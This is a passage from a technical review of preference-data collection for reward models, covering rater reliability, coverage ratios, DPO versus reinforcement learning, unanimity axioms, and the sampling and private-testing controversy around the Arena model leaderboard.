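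Some of these shifts probably reflect chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Participants also chose their own topics, so the age effect may reflect different questions as well as different tastes. Each demographic group had its own adaptive schedule of pairs, so the groups did not see the same mix of opponents. The statistical model can correct for this only if its assumptions hold, including that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics are additive.

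Estimating a separate ranking for each group requires far more data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reduced a later version of the HUMAINE data from 33 models to 15 so that each group's comparisons were well enough connected. The smallest ethnic group still had only 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair of models. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer data set from several countries, describes PRISM's national samples as too small to train country-specific models.

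### Predicting missing judgements from similar raters

A designer can use one rater's judgements to predict those of another who agreed with them on the items both rated, instead of relying on demographic groups. Matrix factorization, which filled in the missing Polis votes, does this for all raters at once.

The prediction assumes that people who agreed on the shared items would also agree on the missing one. It also requires a similar person who judged that item. In the opening example, only the second group compared b with c, so a method that copied its votes would predict that the first group prefers c to b, when it actually prefers b. Testing the method on randomly hidden votes would not reveal this error, because all the votes on that pair come from the second group.

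### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Some raters are careless, and a model can try to give them less influence. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and reliability together. They give each rater s a reliability β_s between −1 and 1 and assume that the rater chooses response w over response l with probability

σ(β_s × (r(w) − r(l))).

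A rater with reliability β_s = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with β_s = 0 chooses at random, and one with β_s = −1 is "adversarial" and tends to pick the worse response. The algorithm alternates between raising the reliability of raters who usually choose the higher-scoring response and recalculating the scores with the new reliabilities.

The researchers tested the method on two data sets with known answers. In the larger one, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. The method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry fit. In the other, which compared the difficulty of reading passages, the method scored 69.59% and Bradley–Terry 68.04%, but an older reliability model reached 70.02%. The benefit was much larger when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters.

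Unlike the age of a face, a preference for religious or secular comfort has no correct answer. Suppose seven of ten raters always choose secular responses and three always choose religious ones. The secular responses get higher scores, so the algorithm assigns the other three raters negative reliability. If that reliability is β_s = −1, a vote for the religious response has the same effect on the scores as a vote for the secular one, and the seven-to-three split counts as ten to zero.

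Limiting reliability to values between 0 and 1 would prevent the model from reversing anyone's vote, but it could still give the minority's votes no weight. A safer approach is to measure reliability on questions with correct answers, or by repeating questions, rather than treating disagreement with the majority as evidence of carelessness. The method also does not fix non-random assignment, and its theoretical guarantees assume that raters and items are matched uniformly at random.

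Simple quality checks can also change the makeup of the rater pool. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters who had judged all 350 conversations, for reasons that included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of the 61 men but five of the 62 women, which reduced the share of men from 50% to 45%. The same-label check would also flag someone who sincerely considers all the conversations safe.

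### Experiments that change the raters

A few studies measure how much results change when some raters are left out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if at least three rated it above 50.

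Drawing raters only from the more consistent half changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so removing the inconsistent raters makes the labels stricter. Demographic and psychological characteristics hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a designer could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters when recruiting.

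The stricter labels are not clearly better. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, so a rater who carefully distinguishes mild cases from severe ones may look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether filtering improves a reward model.

Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from PRISM's US sample, let each group select the language model it rated highest on average, and measured how the wider sample rated that model. Groups of ten chose poor models more often than groups of 100. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size.

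Groups of 100 white participants did better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse for non-white participants. A designer who looked only at the overall average would therefore have preferred the all-white groups.

Replacing one pool of raters with another can change many individual labels without changing the ranking of a small set of models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons among six models. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two pools gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of this disagreement would occur even between two pairs of experts, because the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all comparisons.

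The six models ranked in the same order for both pools, since differences in opposite directions largely cancelled out, but their win rates still shifted by about two percentage points. Jha estimates that if models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, a shift of this size would change the order of at least two of them 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six, 86% with ten and over 99.9% with 20.

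A reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable leaderboard is no evidence that the choice of raters is harmless for training. In safety ratings, groups of raters can also differ mostly in one direction. Aroyo and colleagues found that an expert label and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert rated the conversation unsafe and the crowd rated it safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Replacing the experts with the crowd would therefore make the labels much more permissive, however many crowd members rated each conversation.

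## What a reward model needs its training comparisons to cover

An arena ranks only the models that users have compared, but a reward model has to score responses that no rater has judged. Training then makes the language model produce more of whatever scores highest, including responses that were rare or absent in the raters' comparisons. The scores therefore have to be accurate for the responses the trained model will produce, even when they differ greatly from those the raters saw.

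### The coverage ratio

For a given prompt, let μ(y) be the probability of response y under the distribution the designer sampled from to build comparisons, and π(y) its probability under the trained model. The coverage ratio of y is π(y)/μ(y).

A response with a probability of 0.001 during collection appears about 20 times in 10,000 comparisons, because each comparison contains two responses. If training raises its probability to 0.5, its coverage ratio is 500.

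The largest ratio, C, limits how much the reward model's average squared error can grow. If that average is 0.01 over the collected responses, it is at most C × 0.01 over the trained model's responses. In the worst case, all the error comes from the rare response. An error of 3.2 on that response, which is about 10 when squared, produces an average of 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 during collection but 0.5 × 10 = 5 after training, which is 500 times as large.

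Training makes such cases more likely because it favours responses whose scores are too high. For example, a model might give 1,000 equally good responses a probability of 0.001 each, and the reward model might score each one separately. With about 20 comparisons per response, each score has a standard error of about 0.45, so the highest will be about 1.5 above the average by luck. If the training strength β is 5, training multiplies the odds of that response against an average-scoring one by about 1,800.

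The comparisons also need to cover the prompts that come up in use. If medical questions make up 1% of the prompts in the data but 10% of those in use, the overall ratio for each response to them is ten times the ratio within its prompt, so a ratio of 500 becomes 5,000.

The ratios are even larger for complete texts. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise posts and measured how far each had moved from its starting model. They used the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's responses, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of a response under the trained and starting models. The divergence ranged from 27 to 69. Even at 27, a typical response was about e²⁷, or 500 billion, times as likely as before training. No data set can cover individual texts at such ratios, so a reward model has to rely on features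 that many texts share.

### Features that rarely vary between the two responses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of d features of a response. The features could be the internal representation of a language model without its last layer. A comparison provides information about the weights only through the difference z between the features of the two responses. The matrix

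Σ = (1/n) × Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ

records how much these differences varied over n comparisons. If e is the vector of errors in the estimated weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

eᵀΣe ≤ constant × (d + log(1/δ))/n.

The matrix on the left gives little weight to errors in directions where the compared responses hardly differed, so the bound allows large errors there.

Suppose a designer collects 10,000 comparisons of closely matched responses and scores each response on detail and warmth. The squared difference within a pair averages 1 for detail and 0.01 for warmth. If the differences in detail and warmth are uncorrelated, the standard error of each weight in the reward model is about 2/√(10,000 × average squared difference), which is 0.02 for detail and 0.20 for warmth. If training then makes responses five units warmer, the standard error of the predicted change in reward is 1.0, compared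 with 0.1 for the same shift in detail. Estimating the warmth weight as precisely as the detail weight would take a hundred times as many comparisons of this kind, or pairs that differ ten times as much in warmth.

When each response has its own feature, Σ is the graph Laplacian divided by n, so the earlier analysis of comparison graphs is a special case.

When responses share features, comparisons can also cover a response that nobody judged. In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, one response is formal, one is casual and one is exactly halfway between them. If raters compare only the formal and halfway responses, and 60% prefer the halfway one, a linear reward predicts that 60% would also prefer the casual response to the halfway one. Training can then make the casual response more likely and both judged responses less likely. This is an improvement if people want casual answers,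 but a mistake if they like a moderate tone best.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines the coverage coefficient as the smallest C for which the features of the target model's responses vary, in every direction, at most C times as much as those of the sampled responses. This coefficient can be far smaller than the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target model to its probability under the sampling distribution.

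### Global and partial coverage

Global coverage requires that no possible model has a coverage ratio above C for any response. The collection process must therefore give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. This is extremely demanding because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses, so C would have to be at least 2.5 billion to cover even those.

Song and colleagues define partial coverage as limiting the ratio only for models within a given KL divergence of the starting model. They prove that reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage if the learned rewards are bounded, but that direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model, needs global coverage.

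Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, only the first two of which appear in the data. Suppose the starting model gives each of those two a probability of 0.5 and raters like them equally, so an ideal model would leave both at 0.5. The DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio between the two probabilities changes. A model that gives the first two 0.18 each and the third 0.63 therefore fits the comparisons perfectly, although it most often produces the third response, which nobody has judged. With β equal to 10, which is in the range Kim and colleagues describe as standard, the rewards this model's probabilities imply are wrong by only 0.1 for each judged response.

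Reinforcement learning avoids this failure because it uses the current model's own responses to calculate the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A response the starting model never gives would incur an infinite penalty. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, no response can become more than e^(2β) times as likely as it was under the starting model. That limit is 7.4 when β is 1, but about 22,000 when β is 5.

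In both cases, the gap from the best model is guaranteed to be at most a constant times C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the rewards on the collected responses. Reinforcement learning uses the partial-coverage C, which is never larger than the global one. If C is 500 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 50 times the constant, which is too large to be useful for rewards between −1 and 1. The theory shows which method depends on stronger coverage, but it does not predict how far either will fall short of the best model.

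Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding to DPO a penalty calculated on fresh, unlabelled responses from the current model. GPT-4 judged the results on the summarisation task.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO with the fresh-response penalty | 46.4% | 27.1 |
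| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO with the fresh-response penalty | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. Its score on the MT-Bench test fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with plain DPO but only to 8.09 with the penalty. Fresh responses can therefore help even without new labels, though they cannot correct a reward model that scores those responses wrongly.

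### Pessimism about rarely judged responses

If no more labels are available, a designer can subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimated score, an approach called pessimism. For example, one response might have a score of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, and another a score of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.45. Subtracting two standard errors from each lowers the scores to 0.8 and 0.6, so training favours the first response, whose score is less uncertain.

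Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses and prove that choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 in average reward, however many comparisons there are. The loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best responses, but not those of every response a model could give.

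The calculation is hard for a neural network, whose uncertainty has no simple formula. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect. But this penalty is a weak substitute, because it limits the average change and can still let the probability of one response rise by a huge factor. Raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and lowering all the others to compensate produces a KL divergence of only 2.8, far below the 27 to 69 in the summarisation experiment.

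*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for training directly on the fitted preferences, without pessimism, when the objective includes a KL penalty. These guarantees still depend on how well the data cover the relevant responses. Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has no KL penalty, so the two results are compatible.

When raters disagree, pessimism can also penalize answers that many users would prefer. If the data contain few religious answers, for example, the reward model's scores for them are uncertain, and the pessimism margin lowers those scores further. Only new comparisons can show whether a rare response deserves its low score.

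### Fresh comparisons from the current model

An offline method learns from a fixed set of comparisons. With on-policy collection, the designer samples new responses from the current model, has raters compare them, updates the model and repeats. Coverage improves as training proceeds. If the first update raises the probability of a good response from 0.001 to 0.05, the next 1,000 pairwise comparisons will contain it about 100 times instead of about twice.

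In online training, responses that the reward model overrates become more common, so raters see and reject them. The designer can therefore score uncertain responses optimistically. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) notes that offline and online training handle overestimated rewards in seemingly opposite ways. The online version of its method looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons and also makes a high reward appear achievable.

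Kim and colleagues compare how many labels DPO needs with and without fresh responses. Let C be the feature coverage of the target model, ε the allowed error in the model's weights, and R a limit on how far the target's weights can lie from the starting model's. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of labels is

- at least C/ε² with responses from the starting model alone;
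- about the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε) with fresh responses.

With C equal to 500, R equal to 6 and ε equal to 0.1, the formulas give 50,000 and 3,600. If ε is 0.01, they give 5 million and 360,000. The formulas omit large constants, so these are not realistic label counts, but they show that with fresh sampling, poor initial coverage no longer multiplies the number of labels needed. Higher precision still takes many more labels.

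The result holds only if each batch is large enough for the update to improve coverage. A batch of 100 comparisons has an 18% chance of including a response with a probability of 0.001, so the model may learn nothing about that response from a small first batch. Kim and colleagues suggest using more labels early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters most.

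In one set of experiments, on-policy DPO outperformed the offline version and improved steadily from round to round. However, repeated training on one AI annotator's judgements can make a model overfit to that annotator. Human judgements avoid this risk, but raters have to be available throughout training.

The theory also assumes that all raters share one Bradley–Terry reward. When they disagree, the scores that the fit converges to depend on which responses are compared with each other, as the earlier analysis of pair distributions showed. Each round changes the mix of comparisons, so two rounds may favour different responses even if the raters' tastes stay the same.

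### Candidates that are too alike

Sampling fresh responses from a model reveals little about preferences that those responses never express. If all four candidates for a prompt are secular, comparing them doesn't show who wants a religious answer, and the next model will probably produce secular answers too.

Zhang and colleagues designed the Community Alignment data set to address this problem. They argue that every method for serving people with different values depends on learning those values, and that the responses in existing data sets are too similar for this. In their test, about 15% of conventionally sampled sets of responses included one that leaned towards traditional values, compared with about 60% when they asked the model for responses that represent diverse values.

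This method is called negatively correlated sampling because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. For the first turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, the model wrote three responses this way. The fourth was an ordinary response from Llama, Meta's language model, which keeps the model's usual output in the data. Three of the six possible pairs therefore compare an ordinary response with a deliberately different one.

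Varying the candidates means that the two responses in a pair are no longer independent draws, so a Bradley–Terry fit may not rank responses by average win rate. An instruction to represent different values may also change the responses' length or tone, which makes it harder to tell what raters are responding to. A designer can check for this by measuring how strongly these features correlate across pairs, and can ask for rewrites that change one feature at a time.

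### Choosing the most informative comparisons

With a limited budget, a designer can look for pairs whose predicted score difference is most uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair with the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z, where z is again the difference between the two responses' features. (A small constant added to the diagonal of Σ keeps the calculation stable.)

In the example with detail and warmth, one candidate pair differs by 2 in detail and another by 0.5 in warmth. Their values are 2²/1 = 4 and 0.5²/0.01 = 25. After 10,000 comparisons, their predicted score differences have standard errors of 0.04 and 0.10, so the second pair is more informative, even though its responses look more alike. The designer updates Σ after each batch, which lowers the priority of directions that raters have now covered.

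Kim and colleagues combine this idea with fresh sampling. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed design, calculated before training, that chooses prompts and responses to limit uncertainty in every feature direction. Under their assumptions, two rounds are enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the target. It grows in proportion to d × R²/ε², where d is the number of features. The drawback is having to calculate a separate design for every prompt, using a list of possible responses.

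Neither selection rule accounts for whether a pair is worth asking about. The most unusual features may belong to garbled text, and raters learn little about a model by rejecting nonsense. The rules also depend on the chosen features capturing what raters care about. If the representation contains nothing about religious tone, the rules will not pick pairs that reveal a preference for it. It is therefore sensible to filter the candidates for basic quality and to choose part of each batch at random.

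### Reversing a unanimous preference

Even complete coverage does not guarantee that a reward model follows a preference that every rater shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-fitting linear reward can score response B above response A even though every rater prefers A and has ranked every candidate. This result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses.

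In the following example, 70% of raters want detail and warmth equally, while 30% want warmth and dislike detail. Every rater compares all six pairs of responses and always chooses the one they value more. Response D is the same as C but slightly warmer, so every rater prefers D to C.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Utility for 70% of raters | Utility for 30% of raters | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
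| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1.07 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.43 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The best linear fit gives detail a weight of 0.427 and warmth a weight of −0.215, although every rater likes warmth. Raters choose A over B, A over C and B over C at the same rate, 70%. A reward based on detail alone would not fit these rates, because A has three times as much detail as B and would score three times as far above C. A negative weight on warmth lowers A's score and improves several predictions. It makes the prediction for C and D worse, but only slightly, because the two responses hardly differ. Raters choose D over C 100% of the time, while the fit predicts 49.5%, and changing the weight on warmth to +0.215 would raise this only to 50.5%.

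The scores of C and D differ by just 0.02, but the reward model applies the same weight to every response it scores. With β equal to 5, training would multiply the odds of a response by 2.9 for each unit of warmth it lacks. A model that gave each response its own score would rank D above C, because D has the higher average win rate. The failure comes from having to share weights across responses, which also lets a reward model score responses nobody has judged.

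More flexible reward models can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded weights. Two features and three raters are enough to produce the failure. Their polynomial example needs more responses as the degree rises, from four for degree 1 to 112 for degree 10, so a more flexible model fails only on a larger set of conflicting comparisons. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks that reward models use in practice. How often transformers fail this way is unknown, and real reward models usually learn their features during training instead of keeping them fixed.

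Halpern and colleagues defend the test even though perfect agreement is rare among many raters, because violating it means ignoring the strongest possible consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy add that agreement is more likely among the few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that some developers use to judge responses. If each principle counts as a rater, a reversal means that a less helpful and more harmful response gets the higher reward.

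Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference, including those about unseen responses, if the feature differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and all have the same length. Equal directions alone do not guarantee this. A designer can equalise the lengths after collection by dividing each difference by its length before fitting, which changes the weight on warmth in the example above to about +2.2. Equalising the directions may require collecting new comparisons or reweighting the existing ones.

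Another approach is to enforce unanimity directly. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it finds the candidates that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, then picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule requires the majority winner of each pair and whether that preference is unanimous, so one label per pair is not enough. It also assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each rater's ranking.

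Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of their six possible rankings, because the middle response can never come first or last. Adding a separate correction to each response's score makes every ranking possible, but a response nobody has judged has no correction. Their practical method therefore also penalises the linear part for each unanimous or majority preference it reverses. On a data set called Machine Deliberation, the linear reward trained this way reversed 16% fewer of these preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, so most of the reversals remained.

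### A collection procedure and its stopping checks

These results suggest collecting the comparisons in rounds:

1. Draw prompts from the intended use, and set a minimum number for each topic where mistakes would be serious.
2. For each prompt, sample some responses from the current model and ask for others that express different values or styles. Record how each response was produced.
3. Calculate the feature differences for the possible pairs. Principal component analysis, which Hollender and Kraiczy suggest, finds the directions in which they vary most and least. Add candidates where there is too little variation.
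4. Choose some pairs at random and some for their uncertainty, and assign them to raters at random. Give a few hundred pairs to at least ten raters each.
5. Fit the reward model, train the language model for a limited time, and sample new responses from it.
6. Have raters compare these new responses before adding them to the training data, then run the checks below. If any of them fails, start another round with the new model.

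To check a reward model's accuracy on new responses, developers can group the new comparisons by the win rate it predicted. If it predicted 80% for a group of 100, the observed rate should be within about eight percentage points (two standard errors) of that. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from earlier rounds is not enough, because those responses come from the old distribution.

To check for real improvement, a designer can have raters compare the new model with the previous one on the same prompts. With 400 independent comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the average reward has risen but raters do not prefer the new model, the higher scores probably come from errors in the reward model. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which the true reward rose and then fell as training continued, so a designer should keep earlier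 versions of the model.

One measure of feature coverage is the variance among the new model's responses along each main direction, divided by the variance among the labelled ones. The average along each direction also matters, since a model can become much warmer while its responses remain similar to each other. There is no standard threshold, but at a ratio of 10, the standard error of a typical score difference in that direction is about three times as large as for the labelled responses.

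Developers can count the pairs on which all raters agreed but the reward model scores the rejected response higher. Some pairs need ten raters for this check, because three raters from an evenly divided population will all agree 25% of the time, while ten will do so only 0.2% of the time. If several of the misranked pairs differ in the same feature, developers can collect pairs that differ more strongly in that feature and fit the model again.

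## Coverage in public model-comparison arenas

A public arena collects votes continuously. Users write the prompts, but the operator decides which models answer them, when a new model joins the leaderboard and when an old one stops receiving votes. These decisions shape the comparison graph. The best-known example is Arena, which opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, users learn which two models they compared only after voting. The platform calls each such comparison a battle.

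### How models enter and leave

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a public model joins the leaderboard. Most models need more, because Arena waits until the score stabilises. Developers cannot pause or end the test of a public model once it has started. They can test several unreleased models at a time under anonymous labels, see the results privately and withdraw the models.

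At least one model in every battle must be public, and both are public in at least 20% of battles. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena adjusts these chances to protect the leaderboard and improve users' experience.

If Arena used this allowance in full, 10,000 battles would include 2,000 between two public models and 8,000 between a public model and an unreleased one. Two-thirds of the public models' 12,000 appearances would be against opponents that may never join the leaderboard. These battles still link public models indirectly when two of them face the same unreleased model.

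A thousand votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength give a standard error of 11 Elo points, so the 95% interval extends about 21 points either way. The threshold used to be higher, according to the policy LMArena (2025) published in May.

| Rule | May 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Votes before a public model is listed | 3,000, or fewer if the model already stands clear of its neighbours | At least 1,000 |
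| Sampling weights | 5 for new models, 3 for the top ten, 1 for most others | Usually equal, with adjustments |
| Battles between two public models | No stated minimum | At least 20% |
| Reasons for retirement | Newer models in the same series, or cheaper and better rivals, after 3,000 votes | Similar reasons, or loss of public access, with no stated number of votes |
| Release of leaderboard votes | All of them, from July 2025 | A fraction |

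Outsiders could use the old weights to estimate how often two models should be paired. If the platform drew both models according to these weights, two new models would be paired 25 times as often as two older ones outside the top ten. The current policy does not give weights.

### What reweighting corrects

Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles appear. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes this step so that models with fewer battles get fair treatment. Arena states that this weighting keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities.

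One possible target is the set of Bradley–Terry scores that would fit best if every pair of models met equally often. For this target, unequal sampling affects only the precision of the scores, as long as every pair has met.

The target depends on which models are in the pool. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, battles against models that are no longer on the leaderboard still affect the scores. Because every pair has equal weight, a developer with eight similar models in the pool also supplies eight opponents to every other model. This benefits a model that does well against that family, just as paraphrases of a weak rival benefited a response.

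Pairs of models that were never compared are a bigger problem. If Arena retired one model before adding another, there are no votes between them to reweight. The regression estimates the gap between them from their results against shared opponents, which assumes that those results came from comparable prompts.

Suppose the old model O and the new model N are exact copies. Each wins 50% of English battles against a third model, M, and 80% of battles in other languages, where M is weak. O faced M when 24% of prompts were in other languages, and N faced M when 44% were. O therefore beat M 57.2% of the time and N beat M 63.2% of the time, which puts N 44 Elo points ahead of O. Reweighting the pairs leaves this gap unchanged, because it gives all battles between O and M the same weight. Weighting by language as well would remove the gap, provided O had enough votes in other languages before it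 left the arena.

### How unequal the sampling was

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" combined records of about two million Chatbot Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

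They also compared the largest share of a day's battles that any one model from each developer appeared in: 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These maximums come from about 5,800 battles collected over three months and probably exaggerate typical rates. With 65 battles a day, a model with a steady 20% share would reach about 32% on its highest day by chance. The shares of total data are better evidence of unequal sampling.

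The original *Chatbot Arena* paper proposed a different rule, which favours the pairs of models whose next vote would most reduce uncertainty. Under this rule, a pair with 100 votes would be about 32 times as likely to come up as an equally noisy pair with 1,000. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that the platform used it.

Developers can also train on the prompts their models receive. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a test made of Arena prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test did not improve. An AI model judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment does not measure how human votes would change.

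### Retired models and broken graphs

Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model from an arena affects rankings when the mix of prompts changes. The simulation had 1,000 battles among four models mostly on one task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was retired after the first phase, A and D ranked lower, and B and C higher, than when D stayed.

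If nine in ten early battles concerned the first task, B would beat D in 83% of the early battles. If D stayed for the second phase and the mix of tasks reversed, B's win rate against D across both phases would be 55%. The researchers treat the ranking with all four models present throughout as the true one, but it averages old and new prompts. Someone choosing a model for today's tasks would want a ranking based on the second phase alone.

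Another simulation used seven models with known strengths and 2,000 battles. When any two models could meet, the fitted order was correct, but when only certain pairs could meet, four of the seven were ranked incorrectly. Ford's condition for finite scores predicts this kind of failure. The simulation shows that retiring many models could make an arena's ranking unreliable, but the researchers lacked the full vote record needed to establish whether Arena's own comparison graph had become disconnected.

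### Unpublished variants and Arena's reply

Private testing creates gaps that depend on the results, because a developer can release only the variant with the highest score and leave the lower scores unpublished. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google, mainly by prompting anonymous models to name their developer.

To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise.

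The size of the benefit is also disputed. In one place the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that these figures come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

A simple calculation supports a figure near LMArena's. If 50 identical variants each receive 3,000 votes, their scores have a standard error of 6.3 points, and the highest score will be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, it will be about 25 points too high. New votes after release shrink this overestimate. When variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. LMArena is right that helping developers find their best model is useful.

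But LMArena's answer does not supply the missing scores. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison criticised the company's first response for not addressing this. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) have since used theory and simulations calibrated to Arena data to establish conditions under which a developer can raise its best rank by submitting near-identical models.

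The apparent disagreement over open models' share of the leaderboard's data is mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a claim that the share was 8.8% and gave 40.9% as the true figure. The paper estimates 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%. LMArena did not deny that sampling was unequal, and said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

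### Rule changes since the dispute

Arena began keeping a public list of retired models in June 2025 and introduced the improved reweighting in July. It reported that the new weights widened the intervals and produced more ties. In September it added a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested before release. Arena still allows private testing of several variants and does not follow Singh and colleagues' recommendation to publish all the variants' scores.

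Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. In May it began to count the votes from these battles, which changed the mix of prompts the votes cover. The new prompts are longer and harder than usual, and more of them concern code. Users in these battles favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

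Arena added a term to the regression for each of these biases. Each term removes only an average effect, so if position matters more when two answers are nearly equal, for example, a single adjustment will be too large for some pairs and too small for others. Models that left before March also have no votes from this new source.

In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards. A cut-off like this prevents old votes from influencing the score but widens its confidence interval. If an arena applies the cut-off to only one model, it must still compare that model with others whose votes come from a longer period.

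### Rank spread

In November 2025, Arena began to publish two ranks for each model. The raw rank is the model's place when all models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the 95% intervals allow:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

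The sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists ten models from mid-2025. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro is second, with a score of 1,098 and an interval from 1,082 to 1,114. Its best possible rank is 2 because only the final Gemini 2.5 Pro has an interval entirely above that range. Its worst possible rank among the ten is 6 because five of the other nine models have intervals that extend above 1,082.

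Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can hide a real difference. OpenAI's o3 is fourth on the same list with 1,079 points, and its interval reaches 1,086, so it counts as tied with the Gemini preview. But the gap between them is 18.5 points, with a standard error of about 8.8 if the two errors are independent, so the 95% interval for the gap, about 1 to 36 points, excludes zero. To compare two models, a reader needs the interval for their difference.

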